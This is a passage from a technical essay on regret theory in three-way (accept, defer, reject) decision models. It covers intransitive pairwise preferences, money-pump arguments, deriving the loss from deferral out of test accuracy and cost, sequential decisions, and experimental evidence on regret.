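The sensitivity tests on the heart data fit this explanation. As regret aversion increased, the misclassification rate rose, which Wang and colleagues connect with a smaller deferment region. By their measure, more regret aversion made the method worse. But because the number of deferrals changed at the same time, a change in the misclassification rate in either direction would be poor evidence for or against regret.

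A fair measure would count a loss for every deferral. The simplest version counts each mistake as 1 and each deferral as s, where s is the loss from deferring as a share of the loss from a mistake. Suppose the hospital chooses its 40 deferrals well and makes only 6 mistakes among the rest. Its total loss is 6 + 40s, compared with 20 if it decides every case, so deferring is worthwhile if s is below 0.35. At s = 0.2 the total falls to 14, and at s = 0.5 it rises to 26. If the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious, they need different weights too. Researchers who do not want to choose a value for s could compare methods at the same share of deferred cases.

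Li, Mi and Li (2025), in *A three-way decision model in incomplete ordered information systems with fuzzy pre-decision*, tested the method of Wang and colleagues with a stricter error rate. They sorted 7,384 gas turbine readings into three classes by energy yield and deleted some of the other measurements. Any reading in the wrong region counted as an error, including one wrongly placed in the middle. The method's average error rate over ten trials was 34% with about 0.5% of the entries missing and 45% with about 4% missing. Li and colleagues' own model had an error rate of about 8% in both conditions.

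This result is much poorer than the correlations on the breast cancer data would suggest, though the test may have put the method at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues treat two of the six measurements as better when lower, while the satisfaction score treats every attribute as better when higher. Unless they reversed those two first, the score counted them in the wrong direction. The width also fitted the classes badly. The middle class ran from 120 to 150 on a scale from 100 to 180, and the width was 0.4. Even a score exactly proportional to energy yield would put a reading of 125, which belongs to the middle class, at 0.31, in the bottom region.

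On the 150 flowers of the Iris data, the method's error rate ranged from 10% to 42% over ten trials with 140 values missing. This spread is a reason for caution about the rescaling step. The worst and best alternatives set the scale, so a poor substitute for one missing value in either can shift the scores of all the others.

The stricter rate suits data in which the middle is a real class. It would be too harsh for the hospital, where no patient is truly in between and a deferred patient can still get the right treatment later. There, the penalty for deferring should be above zero but below the loss from a mistake, so someone has to estimate the loss from deferring. A ranking can produce regions without that estimate, but judging whether the regions are good requires it. Deng and colleagues still add up regret and rejoicing over all the alternatives, but they turn the sums into payoffs for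 accepting, deferring and rejecting, and bring back a probability for each case.

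## Whether a best action exists when actions are compared in pairs

Yao's model and comparison with the best action both give each action one expected value, so some action always has the highest value. Loomes and Sugden's original theory instead compares two options at a time, and the value of each depends on the other. With three actions, accepting may beat deferring, deferring may beat rejecting, and rejecting may beat accepting, in which case no action is best.

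### The pairwise rule

Suppose that action A pays x more than action B in some state. Regret theory adds R(x) to the value of A and R(−x) to the value of B, so A leads in that state by

Ψ(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x).

With R(x) = 1 − exp(−δx), the two 1s cancel, which leaves

Ψ(x) = x + exp(δx) − exp(−δx) = x + 2 sinh(δx).

The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is half the difference between the two exponentials. If A gives a worse outcome than B in a state, x and Ψ(x) are both negative. A beats B when the probability-weighted sum of Ψ over the two states is positive. The doctor whose laboratory was closed followed this rule. The lead of 4.76 for treating an infected patient was Ψ(0.5) at δ = 3.

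The three actions form three pairs, each with its own threshold. The letters a, b, c and d stand for the same payoff differences as in Yao's formulas.

| Comparison | Lead in X | Deficit in not-X | First action wins when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or defer | b | a | α = Ψ(a)/[Ψ(a) + Ψ(b)] |
| Defer or reject | d | c | β = Ψ(c)/[Ψ(c) + Ψ(d)] |
| Accept or reject | b + d | a + c | γ = Ψ(a + c)/[Ψ(a + c) + Ψ(b + d)] |

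Without regret, γ always lies between α and β, but regret can move it outside that range because Ψ(a + c) is larger than Ψ(a) + Ψ(c), and Ψ(b + d) may exceed Ψ(b) + Ψ(d) by a different proportion. A best action exists at every p as long as β ≤ γ ≤ α. The employer's and doctor's tables both meet this condition at δ = 3. The values of β, γ and α are 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89 for the employer, and 0.17, 0.33 and 0.68 for the doctor.

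### A table with no best action

A food company has a batch of cheese that is probably safe. It can release the batch, release half and decide about the rest later, or destroy it all. Releasing safe cheese earns a little, but releasing contaminated cheese does a lot of harm. In the invented payoffs below, the worst result in each state is set to 0, which does not affect the decision because Ψ uses only differences within a state.

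| Action | Safe (X) | Contaminated (not-X) |
|---|---|---|
| Release (accept) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Release half (defer) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Destroy (reject) | 0 | 1 |

At δ = 3, Ψ is 0.709 for a difference of 0.1, 1.473 for 0.2, 4.759 for 0.5 and 21.04 for 1. If the cheese is safe with probability 0.9, the three comparisons are:

- release against half: 0.9 × 0.709 − 0.1 × 4.759 = 0.16, so releasing wins;
- half against destroy: the same sum, 0.16, so releasing half wins;
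- release against destroy: 0.9 × 1.473 − 0.1 × 21.04 = −0.78, so destroying wins.

For each of the three actions, the company prefers one of the other two in a pairwise comparison. This cycle arises because doubling the harm from 0.5 to 1 multiplies Ψ by 4.4, while doubling the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies it by only 2.1. Each half of the batch therefore seems worth the risk on its own, but the whole batch does not.

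Here α and β are both about 0.870 and γ is about 0.935, and every p between these values gives a cycle. Destroying beats both other actions below that range, and releasing beats both others above it. The range is narrower with less regret aversion. It runs from 0.837 to 0.848 at δ = 1, and all three thresholds equal 0.833 at δ = 0.

A company that wants a decision at p = 0.9 needs another rule, and its choice matters a great deal. The table compares three rules. One adds up each action's leads and deficits against the other two actions, much as Wang and colleagues' 2023 method does with alternatives.

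| Rule | Release | Half | Destroy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff, no regret | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 | Release |
| Expected regret-adjusted shortfall (lowest wins) | 2.01 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Half |
| Sum of pairwise leads | −0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | Destroy |

The last two rows use the same payoffs, probability and δ but give different results. Saying that a model with three actions "includes regret" therefore does not fully describe it.

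A program that calculates only α and β can miss the problem. Suppose that releasing half is worth 0.55 instead of 0.5 when the cheese is contaminated. Then α is about 0.887 and β about 0.851. They are in the right order, so the program would release the batch at p = 0.9. But γ is still 0.935, so destroying the batch beats releasing it. Checking that α is above β is enough without regret, but with pairwise regret the program must also check that γ lies between them.

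In this example, the cycle disappears once the value of releasing half in the contaminated state reaches about 0.75. Cycles are mainly a risk when deferring is a mediocre compromise, and a good way to defer, like the employer's second interview, prevents them.

### Can it be reasonable to choose in a circle?

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) call this requirement compelling and note that most people want their choices to satisfy it and are disturbed to learn that they don't. But they argue that other considerations sometimes override it.

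One problem they describe is that whoever sets the agenda can determine the result. Suppose the cheese company's board uses pairwise regret at p = 0.9, comparing two actions, dropping the loser and comparing the winner with the remaining action. The chair can get any of the three outcomes by choosing which pair the board compares first. If the board starts with half-release against destruction, half-release wins and then loses to full release. Starting with full release against half-release leads to destruction, and starting with full release against destruction leads to half-release.

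Rules that look sensible can also produce cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which an employer chooses the applicant with the higher IQ score unless the scores differ by less than three points, and then chooses the one with more experience. If three applicants have scores of 115, 117 and 119 and seven, three and no years of experience, respectively, the employer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. This rule belongs to a family that applies a non-linear function to the difference on each attribute and adds up the results. Pairwise regret has the same form, with states in place of attributes.

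*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) points out that a cycle need not be a contradiction, and gives the rules of rock-paper-scissors as an example. That is correct, but it does little to help the cheese company pick an action, because the company's cycle is in the preferences that are supposed to guide its choice. The rules of rock-paper-scissors only determine which move beats which, so a player can accept them without preferring any move to another.

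Loomes and Sugden have a better defence. They argue that if people feel regret and rejoicing, it is not irrational to take those feelings into account. Someone who prefers releasing to half-release then prefers releasing *and having turned down half-release*. Releasing after turning down destruction is a different experience, so a preference about one implies nothing about the other. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept this kind of reasoning when the value of an option depends on what the person rejected.

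Sugden's *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* went on to drop transitivity. For choices between two acts, its other axioms resemble those from which Savage derived expected utility, though some are stronger. A 2011 theorem by Bikhchandani and Segal suggests that pairwise comparisons cannot combine regret with transitivity. As Chang and Liu (2024) summarise it in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, a complete, transitive, monotonic and continuous preference is based on regret if and only if it is expected utility. Chang and Liu found counterexamples to another proposition in Bikhchandani and Segal's paper, on whether gambles with the same distribution must be equally good, so parts of the argument may need repair. For the function Ψ with δ = 3, the cheese table shows that transitivity fails whether or not the theorem holds.

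*Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) gives an exact condition for transitivity in a version of regret theory where the outcomes of the two gambles are independent. That condition does not directly apply to a three-way decision, because the same state determines the payoffs of all three actions. The paper also notes that intransitivity is not necessarily a drawback, even in a theory meant to give advice.

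### Paying to keep what you had

The best-known objection to cyclic preferences is that other people can exploit anyone who has them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a professor whose preferences among three possible contracts, which trade off rank against salary, form a cycle. The dean charges twenty dollars for each change. After three changes the professor has the original contract again and is sixty dollars poorer.

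The cheese company's manager could lose money in the same way. Suppose the manager plans to release the batch, and a broker offers a series of swaps. The manager swaps releasing for destroying, then destroying for half-release, and then pays to swap half-release for releasing. At p = 0.9 and δ = 3, the manager would pay up to about 0.02 for that last swap, a tenth of what a safe batch earns. The manager ends up releasing the batch as planned but has lost the fee.

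A manager who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this by reasoning backwards. At the third offer, the manager would pay the fee and release the batch. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to releasing the batch and paying the fee, which is worse than destroying it. So the manager accepts the first offer, refuses the second, destroys the batch and pays nothing.

Gustafsson's answer is a scheme that works on people with foresight. The broker begins by asking for a fee to go away and leave the plan to release in place. If the manager refuses, the broker will offer to swap releasing for half-release, and after another refusal, to swap releasing for destroying. The manager again reasons backwards:

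1. At the last offer the manager would choose to destroy the batch, because destroying beats releasing.
2. At the middle offer the choice is therefore between half-release and destroying, and half-release wins.
3. At the start the choice is therefore between releasing with a fee and half-release. If the fee is small, releasing wins.

So the manager pays to release the cheese, although refusing every offer would have released it for free. Gustafsson also shows how to extend the scheme to make the victim pay any amount, if adding an equal bonus to every option leaves the preferences unchanged. Pairwise regret meets this condition if payoffs are proportional to money, because Ψ depends only on differences between payoffs.

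Loomes and Sugden had already replied to the older version of the objection in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987). They extended the theory to choices among more than two actions and showed that, under the extended theory, someone with cyclic pairwise preferences neither keeps switching between actions forever nor loses money until bankrupt. We cannot infer from the pairwise cycle what the person would choose when all three actions are available.

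*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* explains that Quiggin (1994), in *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets*, requires a bookmaker who makes a series of offers to keep all the earlier ones open. This requirement blocks the money pump against cyclic preferences, though other money-pump arguments still restrict what a person may prefer.

In the cheese example, a manager who compares every outcome with the best of the three actions prefers half-release to release even before the fee. The manager therefore refuses to pay, takes the middle offer and loses nothing.

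Quiggin's rule prevents the cycle only if all three actions stay in the comparison. If only two are available, the rule compares them with the better of those two, and at δ = 3 it produces the same cycle for p between about 0.898 and 0.952. The rule guarantees a best action on every list, but choices from different lists can be inconsistent with each other.

The dispute is therefore about whether an option should still count once the person has no prospect of taking it. Gustafsson thinks it should not, because an opportunity that a person has lost, or can predict losing, is a sunk cost, and it is irrational to care about it for its own sake. By this reasoning, the manager should leave destroying the batch out of the comparison when the broker first asks for the fee, because the manager already knows it will not be the final result. A regret theorist can reply that the manager could have destroyed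 the batch, and will think about that afterwards if the cheese turns out to be contaminated.

A related defence includes the rejected option in the description of the outcome. "Releasing after turning down half-release" and "releasing after turning down destruction" are then different outcomes, so the preferences do not form a cycle. Gustafsson objects that unlimited freedom to redescribe outcomes would excuse any behaviour. His test treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one of them. He applies it to someone who would stay at home rather than visit Rome, would visit Rome rather than go mountaineering, and would go mountaineering rather than stay at home. Staying at home feels cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson allows the person to care about the cowardice, but not about the alternative as such.

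Actual feelings of regret seem to pass this test just as well as cowardice does. If the manager will feel terrible, that feeling is part of the outcome, and Bell's formula gives each combination of payoff and feeling a value V. Because these values are numbers, they cannot form a cycle. The defence is much weaker for a company that uses R only as a formula, where nobody will feel regret.

Another way out is to plan to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan. According to Gustafsson, the difficulty is that at the last offer the manager prefers destroying the cheese to releasing it. Following the plan then means acting against that preference because of an earlier decision.

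The money pump may matter less for a practical decision rule than this suggests. Gustafsson says the argument is meant to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that they are harmful in practice or that anyone is likely to meet the broker. One possible case of exploitation is enough to show irrationality. A hospital or a lender has more reason to worry about the agenda, since staff do consider options two at a time and somebody decides the order.

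### Adding an action

If rejected options affect the value of the chosen one, adding an option can also change the choice among the others. Adding deferment does not change the choice between accepting and rejecting if regret is measured against the best action in each state. Under the usual payoff ordering, deferring never has a higher payoff than the better of those two actions in either state, so adding it changes neither the highest payoff in each state nor the regret from accepting or rejecting.

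At δ = 3, for example, a doctor who compares outcomes with the best action ranks treating above sending the patient home when p is above about 0.31. This threshold is the same whether the laboratory is open or closed, so opening it can lead the doctor to test but can't reverse the order of the other two actions.

The rule that adds up pairwise leads lacks this property. If the cheese is safe with probability 0.925, the sums are 0.08 for releasing, 0 for half-release and −0.08 for destroying, so the company releases the batch. Now suppose the company cannot release half because the cheese comes in a single sealed container. Destroying beats releasing by 0.21, so the company destroys the batch. It was not going to release half anyway, so it is hard to see why losing that option should make the cheese too risky to sell.

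Some dependence on the list of actions is easier to defend, such as the rise in the employer's rejection threshold when there was no budget to hire. Anyone who thinks regret should count will probably accept that result, because people do not usually blame themselves for not taking an action that was unavailable.

### Adding a rival

Models that compare alternatives depend on which other cases are in the pool. They avoid cycles by reducing each case to a score, an advantage over comparing cases directly in pairs, which can produce cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three students competing for a scholarship, each with marks in only two of three subjects. The first has an A in English and a B in mathematics, the second a B in English and an A in history, and the third an A in mathematics and a B in history. In experiments, people gave more weight to the subject that two candidates have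 in common. Someone who does this prefers the first student to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so there is no overall winner.

The drawback of using scores is that adding an alternative can change them, or change the losses that the model derives from them. With Jia and Liu's losses, θ = 0.2, and a pool whose scores run from 0.3 to 0.7, an alternative at 0.5 is as far from the best as from the worst, so its thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows what happens when one more alternative is added and the other scores stay the same.

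| Newcomer | β | α | If p = 0.3 | If p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 | Defer | Defer |
| Scores 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.89 | Reject | Defer |
| Scores 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.67 | Defer | Accept |

Adding a strong newcomer doubles the loss from wrongly accepting the middle alternative, and adding a weak one doubles the loss from wrongly rejecting it. A newcomer rated between 0.3 and 0.7 has no effect. These effects occur even without a regret function. If a model also derives p from closeness to the best rating, the strong newcomer lowers the middle alternative's p too, from 0.5 to 0.33 on a single attribute, while β rises towards it.

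Such dependence can be reasonable when places are limited. Suppose three applicants with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 apply for two posts. The applicant with 0.5 gets the second post, but would lose it if someone with 0.9 also applied. Nothing about the applicant with 0.5 would have changed, but hiring that person would mean turning away a better one.

The formula fits badly even in this case. If there were three posts, the middle applicant would still get one after the newcomer arrived, but the formula ignores the number of posts and raises the thresholds anyway. It also lowers them when a hopeless candidate applies, even though this creates no extra post and scarcity therefore gives the employer no reason to become more willing to hire the middle applicant. The lower thresholds give anyone who favours the middle applicant a reason to encourage hopeless applications. Quiggin's assumption about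 dominated options rules out this kind of manipulation for actions, but these models have no equivalent assumption for alternatives.

The dependence is indefensible in diagnosis. The arrival of someone with worse symptoms should not change the decision for a patient with a 0.3 probability of infection from further testing to being sent home. If there is only one bed, the hospital may have to give it to the other patient, but that does not change the first patient's need for a test.

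A new option can sometimes provide information about the others. If a shipyard has only seen cabin designs that score up to 0.7, a new design that scores 0.9 may show that the yard's standards were too low, and that a design scoring 0.5 is less likely to be good than the yard had thought. The yard should then lower p for the 0.5 design. The losses from accepting or rejecting that design should change only if the new one affects what the yard can do with it, for example by taking its place on the ship.

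## What deferring is worth and whether it can be regretted

Every threshold so far depends on a value that somebody chose for deferring. The employer's table gives another interview a payoff of 0.8, and the models based on alternatives set the loss from deferring at a fixed fraction θ of the loss from a mistake. But deferring only postpones the decision. After the interview, the employer must still hire or reject the applicant, and may choose wrongly. The loss and regret from deferring should therefore follow from what the interview costs and how often it leads to the wrong decision.

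### Deriving the loss from a test

Suppose that the interview gives the right answer with probability q, for good and poor applicants alike, that it costs k, and that the employer follows its result. A mistake has a loss of 1. The total loss is then k if the interview is right and 1 + k if it is wrong, which averages

qk + (1 − q)(1 + k) = (1 − q) + k.

With q = 0.9 and k = 0.05, deferring has a loss of 0.15 in each state. Yao's formulas give α = q − k = 0.85 and β = 1 − q + k = 0.15. The interview is worth holding for some applicants only if q − k is above 0.5, so at this accuracy k must be below 0.4.

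The employer is right to follow the result throughout this range. At p = 0.85, for instance, the probability that the applicant is good falls to 0.39 after a bad interview. The employer would overrule the interview only when p is above 0.9 or below 0.1, where the interview isn't worth holding.

If a mistake has a loss of L instead of 1, the matching deferral fraction is θ = (1 − q) + k/L. For the same interview, θ is 0.15 when L is 1, 0.35 when L is 0.2, and 0.6 when L is 0.1, which leaves no deferment region. A model that fixes θ for every case assumes that an inquiry's cost falls whenever less is at stake. In Sun and colleagues' cabin example, wrongly accepting design 7 has a loss of 0.012, so with θ = 0.2, deferring it has a loss of 0.0024 if the design is not good, and further study can't cost more than that. If the study costs the same whether or not the design is good, it must judge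 good designs correctly about 80% of the time to match the loss from deferring a good design. A shipyard might have such a study, but nobody checked whether one does.

Delay can also make an action unavailable. Suppose one applicant in five takes another job before the interview. The loss from deferring a good applicant rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.33, while the loss from deferring a poor one falls to 0.13, because a poor applicant who leaves can't be hired by mistake. The acceptance threshold drops from 0.85 to about 0.73. A single θ can't represent these different deferral losses when the two mistakes have equal losses.

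### Regret depends on how the deferred case ends

The usual way to add regret is to apply f, the regret-adjusted shortfall, to the average loss from deferring. At δ = 1, f is 0.312 for deferring (a loss of 0.15) and 2.718 for a mistake (a loss of 1), so α rises from 0.85 to about 0.885.

But no employer ever ends up with a shortfall of 0.15. It is 0.05 if the interview was right and 1.05 if it was wrong. Averaging the regret over these two results gives

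0.9 f(0.05) + 0.1 f(1.05) = 0.091 + 0.291 = 0.382,

and an α of about 0.860. Only about a quarter of the apparent effect of regret remains. The shortcut always errs in this direction, because f is convex and its average over two different shortfalls is higher than its value at the average shortfall.

The error is larger in the doctor's table. Testing has a shortfall of 0.1 in both states, which fits a test that misses 12% of infections, gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients, and accounts for 0.04 of the shortfall even when its result is right.

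| Deferment range | No regret | Regret on the average loss | Regret averaged over results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, δ = 1 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.115 to 0.885 | 0.140 to 0.860 |
| Employer, δ = 3 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| Doctor, δ = 3 | 0.20 to 0.67 | 0.11 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.63 |

For the doctor, regret now lowers the acceptance threshold instead of raising it. Sending an infected patient home is the most regrettable result in the table. Treating at once rules that out, but testing leaves a 12% chance of it.

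How far regret favours deferring thus depends on how much of the loss from deferring comes from the interview's cost and how much from its errors. With θ = 0.2 and δ = 3, α is about 0.95 for a perfect interview that costs 0.2, 0.84 for one that is 90% accurate and costs 0.1, and 0.80 for a free one that is 80% accurate. Regret has no effect in the last case because a free interview either prevents the mistake completely or leaves it as it was.

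Regret can even remove a deferment region, which it could not do when the shortfall from deferring was certain. Without regret, an interview that is 70% accurate and costs 0.17 is worth holding for candidates with p between 0.47 and 0.53. At δ = 3, it is not worth holding for any candidate, because an interview that misleads the employer makes the shortfall 1.17 instead of 1, and f rises steeply there.

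The case for averaging depends on when people feel regret. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, extend regret theory to two-step decisions and argue that regret about the first step is not settled until the results of the second are known. In their example, an investor has chosen a risky project over a safe one and then gets bad news about it. Abandoning the project makes regret certain, while continuing leaves some chance that the original choice will turn out well. Regret about the first decision can therefore affect the second. For f this effect is tiny, as having paid for the test changes the doctor's later threshold for treating by about 0.001.

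The shortcut would be easier to defend if someone else made the later decision. A family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist may not feel responsible for the specialist's mistake. In *The use of crying over spilled milk*, Zeelenberg (1999) reports that people feel more regret the more responsible they feel for an outcome, but notes that some researchers think regret can occur without responsibility.

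Zeelenberg notes that people may put off a decision to gather information or avoid making the wrong one, but that they can regret inaction too. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, propose that people regret a decision less when they can justify it better. On this view, an employer who lost a good applicant while checking references would regret it less than one who did nothing with the application. The function f treats the two cases alike because it depends only on the size of the shortfall.

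### When nobody learns what would have happened

These calculations also assume that the employer always finds out whether the applicant was good. That is realistic after hiring someone, but the employer may never hear of a rejected applicant again.

Bell took up this problem in *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983), which includes cases where people never learn the results of the options they didn't choose. According to Krähmer and Stone, Bell expected a sure thing to become more attractive when the person who takes it won't learn how the gamble turned out, and suggested that experiments focus on this prediction.

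For *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996), Zeelenberg and colleagues offered people two equally attractive gambles, one safer than the other. Everyone would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some would also learn the result of the safer gamble even if they didn't choose it, and others the result of the riskier one. In all three experiments, people tended to choose the gamble whose result they would learn anyway, so that they would never find out what they had missed. In one experiment, people who expected this extra feedback also mentioned regret more often when they justified their choices.

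This pattern is more than a general dislike of risk, since the same motive made some people cautious and others bold. Larrick and Boles (*Avoiding regret in decisions with feedback*, 1995) found a similar effect of feedback in a negotiation exercise. Field evidence comes from the Netherlands, where one lottery draws winning postcodes, so people who didn't buy a ticket can learn from their neighbours that they would have won. Krähmer and Stone cite a study in which anticipated regret predicted who played this lottery but not who played the ordinary state lottery. However, they also cite a tax-reporting experiment in which expected feedback made no difference.

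To see how this affects the rejection threshold, we can shift the employer's payoffs so that turning someone away is worth 0 in both states. Hiring then gains 1 if the applicant is good and loses 1 if not. This only subtracts a constant from the payoffs for poor applicants, so the earlier thresholds stay the same. Now suppose the employer never learns whether the applicants it turned away, either before or after an interview, were good.

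One possibility is that the employer feels no regret about what stays unknown. Another follows Krähmer and Stone, whose decision maker compares the result with the best estimate of what another option would have brought. With the 90% interview and δ = 1, the rejection thresholds are:

| After turning someone away, the employer | β |
|---|---|
| feels no regret in any case | 0.15 |
| always learns whether the applicant was good | 0.14 |
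| never learns, and compares with the best estimate | 0.24 |
| never learns, and feels no regret about it | 0.32 |

Regret lowers the rejection threshold slightly when the employer always learns whether an applicant was good, and may double it when the employer never finds out about the applicants it rejected. In the last row, an applicant with a 30% chance of being good gets no interview, because an interview might lead to a bad hire that everyone will see, while a rejection leaves nothing to regret. The employer also becomes more reluctant to hire without an interview, and α rises from 0.86 to about 0.92.

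A doctor and a lender with the same regret aversion could therefore move their rejection thresholds in opposite directions. An infected patient who was sent home is likely to come back sicker, so the doctor finds out about the mistake. The lender never learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid the loan.

The estimate of 0.32 is probably an upper limit. Kirkebøen and Teigen (2011), in *Pre‐outcome regret*, argue that people often feel regret before the main outcome is known, while nearly all studies look at regret afterwards. An employer can regret a hasty rejection the same evening without any news of the applicant, and such regret would bring β back down.

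The higher threshold is hard to accept as advice, because the firm loses the same good applicant whether or not anyone finds out. An expected-loss rule would keep β at 0.15. If regret is a real harm, as Bell argues, then ignorance is a real benefit, and the employer has a reason not to follow up on rejections. The firm could bring the threshold back down by tracking where its rejected applicants go, so that its recruiters learn of their mistakes. At δ = 1, that alone could lower β from 0.32 to 0.14.

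Feedback on one case can also affect the decision on the next. Zeelenberg describes an experiment from *Consequences of Regret Aversion 2*, by Zeelenberg and Beattie (1997). People proposed how to split a sum of money and then learned how much less the other player would have accepted. Those who had offered 10 guilders too much made lower offers in the next round than those who had offered 2 guilders too much, and their reported regret accounted for the difference. Similarly, a recruiter who hears that a rejected applicant has thrived elsewhere may be too generous to the next applicant, who is no more likely to do well.

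### Deferring in stages

The interview above always leads to a decision, but many inquiries leave some cases open. A sequential three-way decision sends those cases to another level with more information. In the standard scheme, as *Sequential three-way decisions with a single hidden layer feedforward neural network* (2023) describes it, each level before the last accepts some cases, rejects others and passes the rest on. The last level can only accept or reject any cases that remain.

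The value of deferring then depends on how many stages are left, and can be found by working backwards. Suppose the employer can hold two interviews with independent errors, each 90% accurate and at a cost of 0.05. With no interviews left, the employer hires anyone with p above 0.5. With one left, the thresholds are 0.15 and 0.85, as before.

With two left, take an applicant near the acceptance threshold. After a good first interview the employer hires, and after a bad one holds the second, which has an expected loss of 0.15. The expected loss from deferring is

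0.05 + 0.1(1 − p) + 0.15[0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)],

where the square bracket is the probability of a bad first interview. Hiring at once has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.917, and by symmetry the rejection threshold is about 0.083.

| Interviews still available | β | α |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| One | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The deferment range narrows as fewer stages remain, even though each interview has the same cost and accuracy and the employer feels no regret. A model that uses one θ at every level can't capture this narrowing, so it defers too little at the start, when a mistake can still be corrected, or too much near the end. Someone who sees an employer become more decisive from stage to stage could also mistake the narrowing for a change in regret aversion.

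### Eight patients and four levels of evidence

*Sequential three-way group decision-making for double hierarchy hesitant fuzzy linguistic term set*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), combines regret with a sequence of this kind. They use the example of abdominal pain to explain why they work in stages. A patient with no alarming symptoms can wait, and needs an endoscopy, which can have side effects, only if the pain persists.

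Their method replaces losses with what they call relative perceived utility. It starts from the gains described earlier, in which deferring gives a share η of the gain from the right action. It raises each gain to the power 0.88, so that extra gains count for a little less, and adds regret with δ = 0.3. It then averages the results over the attributes in use at that level and chooses the action with the highest expected value.

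The example concerns lupus, an autoimmune disease that affects many organs and is hard to diagnose from any single sign. Three experts rated eight women on six indicators, using phrases such as "a little high". Accepting means diagnosing lupus and treating it immediately, deferring means running more tests, and rejecting means giving no treatment but monitoring the patient regularly. The procedure starts with the most heavily weighted indicator and adds others level by level.

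| Level | Indicators added | Diagnosed | Monitored only | Still deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Antibodies to double-stranded DNA | 2 | 1, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 2 | Antinuclear antibodies | none | 8 | 3, 4, 7 |
| 3 | Complement proteins, joint pain | 4 | none | 3, 7 |
| 4 | Skin damage, kidney involvement | none | none | 3, 7 |

Half of the patients had a decision after one indicator, which Luo and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency. Deciding early is a gain if the decisions are right, but the example can't show whether they are, because the experts were simulating a consultation from their own experience and there is no later diagnosis to compare with the results. Patient 2 went straight to treatment on an indicator that one expert rated as high as possible, another below the middle of the scale and the third exactly in the middle.

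Their ranking of the patients after the first level differs from the final one only in the position of patient 8 relative to the others. In another of their examples, with five emergency suppliers, one supplier moved from fourth at the third level to second at the last. The method provides no way to tell in advance whether early information will be enough, as it was for the patients, or misleading, as it was for the suppliers.

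The choice of η matters more than regret here. If we ignore regret and the power 0.88, a free test that is right with probability q yields a share q of the gain, so η = 0.6 describes a free test that is right 60% of the time. A consultation between three specialists should do better than that. η also stays at 0.6 on every level, although a patient deferred at the first level has three more rounds to come and a patient deferred at the fourth has none.

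On breast cancer data from 30 patients, Luo and colleagues found that no one was deferred at the first level when η was 0.5 or less. The model should behave this way, because a test that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss and isn't worth waiting for. (With the power 0.88 included, the cut-off is nearer 0.45.) But they call the result evidently unreasonable and exclude such values. They also found that the classifications were unstable at η = 0.6, the value in the lupus example, and became stable only from 0.7. They varied η and two parameters that control which patients count as similar, but not δ, so these tests don't show what regret contributes.

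The method also gives new evidence too little weight. In the lupus example, only patients with identical ratings count as similar, so a patient's probability of having lupus is in effect a weighted average of that patient's own ratings. If two independent tests would each raise an even chance to 0.8, together they raise it to about 0.94, but averaging them gives only 0.8. This may be part of the reason patients 3 and 7 remained deferred after all six indicators. The standard scheme would have forced a decision on them at the last level. Leaving them deferred is sensible if the hospital can order further tests, but those tests are then another level with its own cost and accuracy.

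### Measuring what deferral costs

An organisation can replace θ with measurements if it keeps records of its deferred cases. For each one it needs the probability at the time of deferral, the cost of the inquiry and the delay, the final decision and, where possible, the true state. These records give separate error rates for good and poor cases, and show how often a case was lost during the delay.

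The true state is hardest to find out for rejected cases. A lender that never lends to people it has rejected can't estimate how many of them would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of them, accept the extra losses and learn its error rate among rejections. A hospital can instead call patients a few weeks after sending them home. Either approach would also change the feedback decision makers expect and, if the experiments are a guide, the regret they anticipate.

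With 100 deferred cases whose true states are known, an observed accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Since α = q − k, the acceptance threshold is uncertain by the same amount. Regret at δ = 1 moved that threshold by 0.01, and estimating q to within 0.01 would take about 3,500 cases.

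## Whether people show the regret the models assume

Researchers usually justify adding regret to three-way decisions by saying that real decision makers feel it, which few people would dispute. But the regret function relies on a more specific assumption, that people give large differences between outcomes more than proportional weight and that this changes what they choose. Experimenters have tested this assumption since the 1980s, and the later results are less favourable to it than the early ones.

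### Matched outcomes and split events

Under regret theory, a choice between two gambles can depend on which of their outcomes occur together. Suppose one ball drawn from a hundred decides both gambles. Gamble A pays €12 on 30 of the balls, and gamble B pays €5 on 60. The two sets of winning balls can overlap or be separate.

| Arrangement | Balls | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 1–30 | €12 | €5 |
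| | 31–60 | 0 | €5 |
| | 61–100 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate | 1–30 | €12 | 0 |
| | 31–90 | 0 | €5 |
| | 91–100 | 0 | 0 |

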